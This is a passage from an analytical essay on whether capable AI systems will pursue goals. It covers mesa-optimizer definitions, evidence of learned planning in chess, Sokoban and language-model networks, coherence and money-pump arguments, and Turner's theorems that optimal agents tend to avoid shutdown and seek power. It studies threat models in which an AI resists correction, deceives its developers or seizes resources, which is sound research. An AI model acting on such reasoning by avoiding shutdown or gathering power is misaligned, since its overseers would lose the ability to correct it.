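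The definition in Hubinger and colleagues' paper covers selection and leaves out control. Demski thinks it makes sense to exclude bottle caps, but the definition also excludes plants, which achieve complicated results in complicated surroundings without any apparent search. It may also exclude guided missiles, since a missile can track its target and calculate a course from a formula without comparing alternatives. In that case, the missile has no goal in the mesa-optimizer sense, even though it is dangerous to the people in the target.

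The distinction also explains part of the trouble with baselines in Yudkowsky's measure. A selection process has a list of options and a scoring rule, so an observer can compare its output with a random pick from the list. A controller such as a missile follows one path, and the observer has to decide what else it could have done. Demski therefore considers a controller's optimization power much more subjective.

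Many systems combine the two. A chess program is a controller, since it has to win the actual game and can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller is the best way we know to make it powerful. He suspects systems begin to look like agents somewhere before that point. A powerful controller without internal search might still do severe damage, but it would not work out in advance that it should behave well until it was strong enough to rebel. If that is right, finding no search inside a system would be a reason to worry less about deliberate deception, though not about every kind of misaligned behaviour.

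Demski isn't sure that his distinction between selection and control sorts systems into kinds. He considers natural selection a clear case of selection, yet every generation has to survive, which sounds more like control. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, and that some systems are best analysed in both ways.

### Searching for answers and having learned them

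Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes direct from amortised optimizers. A direct optimizer works out the best response when it meets a situation, as a chess program does when it searches the tree of possible moves. An amortised optimizer has learned from many examples of problems and good solutions to go straight from a problem to an answer, much as a chess player can move without calculating in a position they have seen a hundred times. It is called "amortised" because learning takes a lot of computation but each later answer takes little, so the computation used for learning is spread over many answers.

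In chess, a direct optimizer needs only the rules and enough computing power, whereas an amortised one has to be trained on millions of games. Almost all modern machine learning, including the training of language models, produces amortised optimizers in Millidge's sense. On his account, these systems run by repeating and extending the kinds of behaviour that earned reward during training, not by trying to get reward.

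Millidge thinks the difference matters a great deal for safety. With more computing power, a direct optimizer can find a strategy unlike anything it has done before. An amortised one should mostly stay close to its training data, so developers can learn more about it from its past behaviour and can make it safer by choosing the data. He says the dangerous AI Yudkowsky pictures is a direct optimizer of unlimited power. He expects real systems to be mixtures in which the amortised part dominates, though he is highly uncertain. Humans seem to be mixtures too. According to cognitive science research he describes, people mostly act on learned responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and plan when the task is new and they have the energy.

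In these terms, the worry about mesa-optimizers is that amortised training might produce a direct optimizer, if the best way to give good answers is to search for them. Millidge thought this was hard for the usual networks, because they produce an output in a fixed number of steps, and a search needs repetition and branching. But he noted that a language model can get around this limit. It produces text one piece at a time and uses what it has already written as input, so it can carry intermediate results from one run of the network to the next. He regarded prompting a model to write out its reasoning as a way to get a basic form of planning. Developers now train reasoning models to do this at length, which makes the fixed number of steps much less reassuring than it was.

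### Goals as a way of predicting

All of these distinctions require some knowledge of how the system works, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test that doesn't. We can predict a chess program's next move by tracing its code, or by assuming that it wants to win and looking for the best move. Dennett called prediction from assumed goals and beliefs the "intentional stance". He held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps predict its behaviour.

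MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a system with policy $\pi$, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action in each situation, and a suspected utility function $U$, the definition is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^{\text{maxent}}} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{\text{maxent}}(D \mid \text{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\text{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

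Here $D$ runs over the system's decisions, $\text{Pa}_D$ is the information available for each decision, and $|\text{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. The term $\pi^{\text{maxent}}$ is a model of something that pursues $U$. There is one such model for each level of success, from hopeless to perfect, and each behaves as randomly as its level of success allows, so the measure can detect clumsy pursuit of a goal as well as perfect pursuit. The formula takes how well the best of these models predicts the system's actual choices and subtracts how well random guessing would predict them.

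The paper's example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives that direction a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability for what the mouse does is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

Guessing gives $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero. With logarithms to base 2, as in Yudkowsky's measure, the maximum would be exactly 1 bit. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its success at avoiding cheese is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

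If nobody knows what a system's goal might be, researchers can score its behaviour against a whole class of utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares where a simulated agent has to reach a goal while the wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff. When they made the agent's choices more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to as many as four along each edge, the score for the official goal also fell, since reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. But the highest score across all the candidate goals stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and a goal that rewarded only those squares explained its behaviour better than the official one did.

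The measure differs from Dennett's test because it compares predictions based on the goal with random guessing, not with a mechanical account. If a room is too cold half the time, a thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm gets the same 0.69 as the perfect mouse. A one-line rule about the switch would predict its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention an alternative by Orseau and colleagues (2018), which estimates the probability that a system is an agent as opposed to "just a device". That comparison is closer to what people usually mean when they ask whether something really has goals.

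The score also depends heavily on what one measures. A system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing exactly those actions, which is the brick problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by scoring goals that concern the results of the actions. They see little insight in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces. A system that strongly pursues something nobody thought to measure can get a misleadingly low score, so they warn that a low score need not mean that there is no goal. They treat the score as the amount of evidence of goal-directedness that the chosen variables provide.

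Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their counterexamples are weak. In one, the maze contains no cheese, so wandering is as good a strategy as any and looks the same as searching for cheese. But the formula gives every mouse in that maze a score of zero, which seems the right amount of evidence. Their mouse beside a black hole also scores zero, since it ends up in the hole whichever way it runs.

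Their point about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. In a maze with one piece of cheese, all three goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score. Their predictions differ only if someone changes the maze, for example by offering bread, and the possible changes are endless. This is the red door problem from the observer's side. Rajcic and Søgaard also show that the calculations soon become unmanageable when a second mouse joins the first and each has to guess what the other will do.

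Two other proposals try to avoid some of these difficulties. Rajcic and Søgaard describe one by Everitt and colleagues that first estimates what a system can do, then measures how fully it uses those abilities on a task. This separates a system that doesn't pursue a goal from one that tries and fails. Xu and Rivera instead train a classifier to recognize goal-directed networks from their internal activity. They assume that networks trained on rare rewards are more goal-directed than those trained on frequent ones. Rajcic and Søgaard object that such a classifier still can't distinguish a goal from a slightly more specific version of it.

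### Looking for search inside trained networks

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer, partly because researchers understood so little of what happened inside one. Chess has since become a good place to look, because researchers know what looking ahead in chess should involve. The engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network, which examines the position and suggests moves, with a hand-written tree search, which explores where those moves lead. The complete engine is therefore an optimizer by design. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) examines whether the network looks ahead even without the search program.

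Leela's chess network might not need to look ahead, because a network can play well by recognizing useful patterns in the current position, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once. Leela's network keeps separate internal values for each square of the board, so Jenner and colleagues replaced the values for individual squares and observed how the network's choice of move changed. The values for squares involved in later moves had an unusually strong effect on that choice. A simple probe, a small model that takes the network's internal values as input, could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network rated one line clearly best. Their claim of look-ahead covers only certain positions.

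Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also processes several possible lines of play, which is closer to search than following a single line. But the amount of look-ahead varies greatly between positions. Both studies partly support the prediction about chess in Hubinger and colleagues' paper, since training produced something like a small search that nobody programmed.

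Look-ahead in a network doesn't necessarily determine its move. Another study of Leela, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), reports that learned priors, meaning preferences for some kinds of move over others, can override the look-ahead. The network may find the winning move partway through its calculation and still suggest a different one. A researcher who predicted its moves from the search alone would therefore sometimes be wrong. This is a problem for the idea that we can predict what a system will do in new situations from its internal algorithm.

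A network that plays Sokoban is a clearer case of planning. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and since boxes can't be pulled back, one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019 researchers used reinforcement learning to train a network called DRC to play it, without building in a planning program. The network is recurrent, so it carries information from one step to the next. When the researchers fed it the first view of a puzzle ten times before it had to move, its solve rate improved by 4.7%. The extra time would not help a system that had only memorized responses to what it saw.

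Later work looked for the plan itself. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) finds that the network internally represents whole sequences of future moves, and that this representation causally affects what the network does. The plan improves as the network computes for longer. The network has also learned to "pace", moving about without making progress, which gives it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces the mechanism in more detail. Many parts of the network, which the paper calls path channels, represent the tendency to move in a particular direction soon or later on. Other parts extend these paths from square to square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and cut them back when they run into an obstacle.

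This is planning by any ordinary standard, and much better evidence of internal search than existed in 2019. It is weaker evidence of an explicitly represented objective, the other half of the definition. The marked squares are part of the network's input, so the plans have a target, but the network could extend a path until it connects a box to a square without using a rule that scores complete plans and picks the best. The chess studies don't isolate such a rule in Leela either. They show that the network takes future moves into account, which it might do by recognizing promising positions, without a separate function that scores outcomes.

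Language models plan on a smaller scale. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity already represented the word "rabbit", and the line it wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed this representation, the line ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green". The model evidently chose the last word first and then wrote a line to reach it, even though its training had consisted largely of predicting the next piece of text. But a plan for one line of verse is much more limited than an objective that persists from one conversation to the next.

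Other results suggest that planning inside networks is far from universal. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that networks can do arithmetic using a collection of rough heuristics rather than a general procedure for adding or multiplying. A network can therefore be good at a task that seems to require an algorithm without learning one.

### Different verdicts on the same network

The definitions differ most clearly on Barnett's key-seeking network. The network and its maze form an optimizing system in Flint's sense if the network reaches the keys from many starting points and continues after someone moves it. The network isn't a mesa-optimizer, because it doesn't search. Demski would call it a control process, and Millidge would say it has amortised the problem by learning where to go. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give it a high score for the goal of reaching keys, and a lower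 one for opening chests once keys became plentiful.

Leela's network is harder to classify. One can predict its moves fairly well by assuming that it wants to win, so it also gets a high score for goal-directedness. Whether it is a mesa-optimizer depends on whether a few moves of look-ahead count as search and whether anything inside it counts as an explicit objective. With the search program added, the engine as a whole is clearly an optimizer, but that doesn't make the network a mesa-optimizer, because programmers wrote that search.

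These verdicts lead to different expectations about what a system will do in unfamiliar surroundings. Suppose someone puts the last key behind a wall and leaves a hammer nearby. A network that only moves towards keys it can see will walk along the wall forever. A mesa-optimizer with the same record in training, a good enough model of the world and the ability to use tools might work out that it can break the wall with the hammer. Premise 1 of the argument for danger could be true of either network, since both pursue keys. Under Premise 3, a system will find ways to get resources and resist correction even if it was never trained to do so, which is much easier to believe of the mesa-optimizer.

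## Must a capable system maximize something?

Premise 1, that capable AI systems will pursue objectives, could be a forecast about what engineers will build, but some writers have tried to derive it from capability alone. Omohundro sketched such an argument around 2008, and Yudkowsky later developed it. If the argument works, any sufficiently capable AI will behave like an optimizer, even if its makers intended it as a tool.

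### Paying to go round in circles

The popularity of expected utility in textbooks gives an AI no reason to use it. Yudkowsky raises this problem in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* and answers that agents who choose in any other way suffer losses. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. They have a mushroom pizza and will pay one cent for any swap they like. They pay a cent to switch to pineapple, another to switch to onions, and a third to switch back to mushrooms. They now have the pizza they started with and three cents less. After a thousand rounds of what decision theorists call a money pump, they have lost 30 dollars, although they were glad to make every trade.

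No utility function over pizzas fits these preferences, because the score for onions would have to be higher than the score for pineapple, which would have to be higher than the score for mushrooms, which would have to be higher than the score for onions. Removing the circle allows us to rank the pizzas. But to describe choices between gambles as well, we need more than a ranking. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's choices fit the expected utility formula exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

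- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y for the agent, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when each is only a possible prize in two otherwise identical gambles.
- **Continuity:** if the agent ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it will give up a guaranteed Y for a gamble between X and Z when the chance of X is high enough, but not when it is low enough.

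The coherence argument combines this theorem with money pumps. An agent that breaks any of the four conditions can be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off. A sufficiently capable AI will not accept such trades, so it meets all four conditions and, by the theorem, acts as an expected utility maximizer.

Here, a "maximizer" is only an agent whose choices could be described with a utility function. It doesn't have to use a search procedure or have a utility function written inside it, both of which Hubinger and colleagues' definition would require. The argument would therefore apply to an AI of any design, but its conclusion is also easier to satisfy than it sounds.

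The philosopher Adam Bales examined the argument in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). According to Riley Harris's summary for the Global Priorities Institute, Bales rejects three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and that we can predict the behaviour of agents that maximize it.

### Avoiding losses without maximizing

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses, as the philosopher Elliott Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He reviews the results that AI safety writers cite and finds none that proves an agent must act as if it maximizes expected utility to avoid losses. Some connect conditions on preferences with utility functions but don't address exploitation. Dutch book arguments do concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs. The complete class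 theorem concerns both losses and expected utility, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Showing that agents who violate the four conditions are open to losses requires money-pump arguments, which rely on assumptions about how agents behave.

Thornley mainly challenges completeness. For example, someone might have to choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album and prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone with this gap can't be an expected utility maximizer over these prizes. A maximizer has no preference between two prizes only when their scores are equal, so the album would have to score the same as the egg and the same as the egg plus a dollar. The egg would then score the same with or without the dollar, although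 the person prefers to have the dollar.

A trader could use a money pump on such people too. The trader offers them the album for their egg, then offers the egg back for the album and one dollar. They have no preference against either swap, so they might accept both and end up with the egg and a dollar less.

They might also refuse the second trade. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing something worse than an option you have already turned down. Someone who follows it can swap the egg for the album, but won't then trade the album for the egg minus a dollar, because they have already turned down the egg without the loss of a dollar. Thornley shows that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. The agent avoids the sure loss without becoming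 a maximizer, because its preferences still have gaps.

A critic commenting on Thornley's post calls its title "straightforwardly wrong" and wants a stronger case against completeness. The complaint is fair if the question is what AI will be like, since Thornley shows only that a capable agent could have gaps in its preferences. An AI whose training reduces every result to a single number might well end up with no gaps. But defenders of the coherence argument still can't use money pumps to rule gaps out, and Thornley argues that this also weakens their case for the other conditions. The most careful money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity, by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson, all assume completeness.

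Even assuming completeness, nobody has found a money pump that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity. Bales considers an agent that would rather have a guaranteed B than any gamble between something better, A, and something worse, C, however small the chance of C. It may pay a penny to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or 0.001%. This looks odd, but the agent gets something it wants for each penny. An AI that gave infinite weight to avoiding some disaster would behave this way, and it wouldn't obviously be less capable as a result.

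One reason to expect a capable AI to avoid sure losses anyway is that developers will work hard to make AI competent and will drop less capable systems, and an agent that gives away money for nothing is less competent. But a weakness does no harm if nobody exploits it, and fixing it may take more resources than it saves.

Humans are the most obvious evidence here, because many of them break independence in a famous pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Given the choice between a guaranteed 1 million dollars and a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, many people take the guaranteed million. Given the choice between an 11% chance of 1 million and a 10% chance of 5 million, many of the same people take the 10% chance. If we set the utility of getting nothing to zero, the choices require

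$$0.11\,U(1) > 0.10\,U(5) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.10\,U(5) > 0.11\,U(1)$$

which is impossible. People who choose this way still run companies and build rockets. So a system can be very capable without meeting the four conditions, at least up to the human level.

### A utility function for everything

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raises an objection that would survive even if all the money pumps worked. Take any agent and write down what it would do after each possible history of the world. Then give it this utility function:

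$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent would take action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, first left, then right, then left again. It gets one point for each twitch, so it scores three, the maximum for three steps. If it stopped after the first twitch to pick up a hammer, it would score at most two. The robot therefore maximizes its utility. So does the pizza customer if they get a point for every trade they make and the 30 dollars don't count as a loss.

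The formula needs a small change, because a robot whose battery is about to run out could give up one point to plug itself in and then earn many more by twitching for longer. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* describes a utility function that avoids this problem by ranking the agent's actual history above all others. If the actual history gets a 1 and every other history gets a 0, the robot gains nothing by plugging itself in.

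This is compatible with Thornley's claim that agents with preferential gaps can't be expected utility maximizers, because the two assign scores to different things. Thornley scores prizes, such as the egg and the album, and asks whether the scores fit all the agent's preferences. Shah scores whole histories, including everything the agent did, so some utility function fits any behaviour. In this sense, even the brick from the previous section maximizes utility, since its objective is to behave exactly like a brick.

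The theorem is still useful for describing choices concisely. A thousand possible outcomes form 499,500 pairs, but if the choices between them are transitive, a ranked list of the thousand outcomes describes every choice. Similarly, a thousand scores are enough to describe the choices between the infinitely many gambles over those outcomes. But the theorem allows any scores, so we can't tell from it whether the top outcome is a universe full of paperclips or a particular series of twitches.

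Shah argues that a twitching robot could be intelligent, because some part of it could predict the future very accurately without affecting what it does. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot. But then the reason to expect goal-directed AI is what people build or what training produces, not intelligence itself. He also expects an AI that explicitly represents a utility function internally to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple. The kind of optimizer that Hubinger and colleagues describe is therefore a much better reason for worry than a utility function that an observer has made up afterwards.

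Bales similarly thinks that working out what goals an AI is likely to have, if any, is at least sometimes more important than having a formal model of how it makes decisions.

### Preferences about the world

The usual reply to Shah is that nobody had his kind of utility function in mind. The pizza customer looks foolish because we assume they care about pizza and money, not about trading for its own sake. Arbital makes this assumption fairly openly, since its argument starts from things the agent already wants. If the customer's utility depends only on which pizza and how much money they end up with, going round the circle of trades leaves them worse off. Similarly, an AI that cares about the state of the world has a reason to do whatever brings about the state it wants, which is what instrumental convergence requires.

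This repairs the argument by adding the premise that the AI's preferences are about outcomes in the world, which none of the four conditions contains. Defenders usually support this premise by pointing to training. Reinforcement learning grades systems on results, so it should weed out a strategy of going in circles, even if some imaginary utility function favours it. This is a good reason to expect AI with preferences about outcomes, and it gets stronger the more developers train systems that way. But it depends on the training method and applies much less to a system that has learned only to predict text, since nobody graded that system on the effects of its predictions.

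"Outcomes in the world" also has to be broad enough to include some preferences about histories. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to spend time in Paris, which is a preference about a stretch of history. Someone who looked only at the traveller's location and bank balance would wrongly conclude that the airline had run a money pump. Many people also care whether they won a contest fairly or kept a promise. Such preferences can be sensible, so we can't exclude histories altogether. The argument needs an AI that cares mostly about results and rather little about how it gets them.

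Grace accepts Shah's point that coherence is compatible with any behaviour, but thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. Whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences, not on whether an observer can think of preferences that would fit its behaviour. She compares two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the view. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but only the second couple has a reason to change what they are doing.

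Grace imagines an AI assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to a 7-dollar membership with morning classes, then takes a 1-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week and can't attend the extra classes. Shah could easily write a utility function that this sequence maximizes. But if the assistant really wants its owner to have both a gym and money, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards. That gives it a reason to change itself if it can notice the problem and do so, and gives its developers a reason to fix it if it can't. Grace guesses that such repairs usually make a system more goal-directed, because it works against itself less. A system that values a red ball at somewhere between ten and fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start valuing a particular series of trades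 for its own sake.

On this argument, systems face pressure to become coherent but needn't become coherent. "Maximizer" also has a stronger sense here, because the preferences must be real features of the system's internal workings. Grace admits that the pressure may not apply to a system with nothing like a preference inside it. She also doesn't know how strong the pressure is, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years.

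Some attempts to repair inconsistent preferences also don't help. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. Its preferences are still circular, because it values bananas, oranges and pears equally but prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples. Grace suspects that such failures are less common than successful repairs, but she isn't sure.

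### Hard problems and steering

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also make an argument that doesn't depend on coherence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) chose to answer the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* because they could find no single text that the whole AI safety community shares.

The argument starts from hard problems that nobody has solved before. A system can do routine work by repeating what worked, but it can't solve a new problem that way. Suppose the task is to develop a vaccine that survives without refrigeration. If the first twenty candidates fail, the system has to work out why and choose the twenty-first accordingly. If a supplier runs out of an ingredient, it has to find another supplier or a different recipe. Nobody could have written these steps down beforehand, so a system that reliably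 gets to the vaccine is steering towards an outcome. Training that rewards success on such problems will favour systems that steer, whether or not their developers wanted them to have goals. The worry is that the same skill would help a system get round a person who tries to stop it.

"Optimizer" here means something close to Flint's optimizing system, which reaches a small set of targets from many starting points despite disturbances. A system can qualify without complete preferences or a consistent attitude to gambles, and without anyone finding an objective written inside it. Shah's construction doesn't undermine this argument, because a twitching robot will never produce a vaccine. The argument supports premise 1 much better than the money pump argument does.

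The argument also supports a weaker conclusion, as we can see from what Grace calls pseudo-agents, systems that push towards a goal without being utility maximizers. Exact maximization takes more computation than any physical system can do, so every real goal-directed system is a pseudo-agent to some degree, including us. Grace imagines a range of systems that starts with an ordinary thermostat, moves on to one that also controls the windows, and ends with a system that upgrades the house, buys research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. Her "weak pseudo-agents" greatly increase the chance of some result while acting less like maximizers than people do.

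One of Grace's examples is a robot that tidies a house by following an enormous number of rules. If its body is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. The rules get the house tidy, but the robot never looks for a new way to do it, and no rule leads it to think about improving itself. In Flint's terms, it is an optimizing system with a small basin of attraction. The argument from difficulty doesn't apply to it, but only because it can't do anything difficult. If someone moved the kitchen upstairs, the robot would need new rules, and Grace herself doesn't expect such a system to pursue its goal reliably in unfamiliar circumstances.

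Grace gives another example that is harder to dismiss, in which AI systems try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan, think about the company's comparative advantage and forecast the market, but they don't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brain, because they don't behave that way. They solve new problems without taking every opportunity to raise profits. People are often like this too. A good lawyer will think of arguments nobody has used before and never consider bribing the judge. Employers often prefer such people, and Grace expects buyers of AI to have a similar preference if stronger maximizers tend to cause damage.

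Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that limits of this kind get harder to maintain as systems become more inventive. A rule against bribery doesn't exclude a method of influencing judges that nobody has thought of yet, and the system is good at finding such methods. So the argument from difficulty shows that a system has to be flexible about some means if it is to solve hard new problems, but not that it has to be flexible about all of them. Whether developers can prevent a system from using dangerous means is an engineering question.

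The argument shows that something has to steer, but not that the AI must do all of the steering. A program that looks for a mathematical proof can reject thousands of failed attempts without affecting anything outside the computer. This is selection in Demski's sense, like the route search in Google Maps. Developing the vaccine also requires control, because it involves experiments, suppliers and months of decisions. If people run the laboratory and the AI only suggests the next experiment, the people and the AI steer towards the vaccine together. Hard problems that require fast action over a long period leave the least room for this division of labour.

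Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, objects to the optimizer argument on different grounds in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026). He argues that no physical computer could evaluate all the interacting variables that matter in the real world, so a complete utility function is impossible. He thinks this also rules out instrumental convergence. But a chess program can't examine every possible continuation either, and it still beats every human player. Grace accepts that exact maximization is out of reach and still finds humans "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". Heylighen argues more convincingly that language models get their goals from the user's prompt instead of from a drive of their own. If so, a different prompt would redirect the model, as a new address redirects a driver using Google Maps. However, this describes how particular systems work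 and doesn't show that future ones must work the same way.

How much steering would be dangerous is a separate question. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, treats goal-directedness as a precondition and defines it as pursuing goals consistently over long periods, which is more than solving one problem requires. One of the six AI safety researchers interviewed for the review thought the systems of the time were probably not goal-directed enough to seek power, and was uncertain how far this would change. Grace distinguishes how strongly each of these pressures pushes AI towards being a maximizer from how close to a maximizer an AI has to be before it causes a disaster. Neither the coherence argument nor the argument from difficulty quantifies either.

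## From pursuing a goal to catastrophe

A system can pursue a goal harmlessly, as a driver does on the way home. According to premise 3 of the argument for danger, such cases are exceptions, and strong pursuit of most goals leads a system to seize resources and resist correction. One argument for this premise is that power helps with nearly every goal. Another concerns what happens when a system optimizes very hard for an imperfect measure of what people want.

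### Means that suit many ends

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* introduces the idea with the example of a visitor to a distant planet who finds a structure of giant metal pipes and superconducting cables. The visitor doesn't know whether the structure makes cars or computers, but can guess that somebody built it for a purpose, since many kinds of manufacturing need a lot of power.

Omohundro and Bostrom reason similarly about AI. Bostrom's list of means that are useful for many goals includes survival, a stable goal, resources, greater intelligence and better technology. He thinks that even a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate people who might threaten it.

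Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that Bostrom conflates the claim that power and resources would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. The argument for danger needs the second claim. A billion dollars would help most of us with our plans, but few of us try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, a robot whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible would only delay the milk if it stopped to gather resources.

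Defenders sometimes answer that acquiring power would have only minor drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are minor is assuming something about the agent's goals. This seems only partly right, because delay and the risk of failure are drawbacks for a great many goals, and both should shrink as a system becomes more capable.

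### Counting goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned the informal argument into theorems about Markov decision processes, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Each process has a finite set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state the agent visits.

Suppose a machine can either press a switch that shuts it down for good or walk into a hallway with three rooms, A, B and C. From the hallway it has to enter one of the rooms and stay there forever. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step, one each, to the four possible outcomes (shutdown, A, B and C). Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other 18.

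The single step spent in the hallway makes no difference to a machine that maximizes its average reward over an endless future. It goes wherever the reward is highest, so it avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases, or 75%. With 99 rooms, it would avoid shutdown in 99% of cases. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a position in the video game Pac-Man where going left means immediate death, while other directions lead to thousands of possible ends. Most reward functions favour staying alive there, even though most of them are nothing like the game's real scoring.

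"Most" has a precise meaning here. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. They prove that at least as many rearrangements favour keeping options open as favour giving them up. This counts all rearrangements equally, whether or not an engineer would choose them or training would produce them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

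The size of the majority depends on the rewards. If three of the four places are worth 1 and the fourth is worth 0, there are only four arrangements. In one of them, shutdown is worth 0, and the machine has a reason to avoid it. In the other three, shutdown is worth 1, so the machine loses nothing by pressing the switch.

The result also depends on how much weight the machine gives to later rewards. If it counts only the reward from its next step, it compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the hallway. Each is higher in half of the arrangements, so the preference for avoiding shutdown disappears.

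Turner and colleagues define power as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well an agent could do from a state onwards:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state $s$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent gets that reward whatever it does. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the hallway has a power of 3/4, the average value of the highest of three draws. Shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average value of a single draw.

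Turner and colleagues conclude from these results that patient optimal agents would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could. But the theorems cover only finite models in which the agent sees everything relevant and behaves optimally. They also establish only where such agents tend to end up, not how they get there, and in some environments gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. The hallway also contains no people to guard the switch, and the agent loses nothing by walking past it. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when a power-seeking agent would take power away from others.

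In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli extend the results beyond optimal behaviour to many decision procedures whose choices change when their goal changes. Suppose a clumsy machine goes to the best of the four places 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. It avoids shutdown 92.5% of the time in the 18 arrangements where a room is best, and 22.5% of the time in the other 6. The machine is therefore still likely to avoid shutdown in most arrangements, although it is far from being a maximizer.

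### What random goals would favour

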